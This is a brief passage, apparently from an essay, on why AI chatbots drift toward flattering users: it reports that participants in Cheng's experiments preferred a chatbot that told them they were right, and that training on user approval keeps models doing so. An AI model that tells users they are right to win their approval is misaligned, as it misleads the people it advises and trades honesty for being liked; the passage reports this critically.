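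People may not choose questions over verdicts, even if questions are better for them. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the chatbot that told them they were right, and a company that trains its models on users' approval will tend to keep telling users they are right. Vallor warned in 2015 that market forces were not pushing technology towards improving people's moral skills, and that somebody would have to design it for that purpose.
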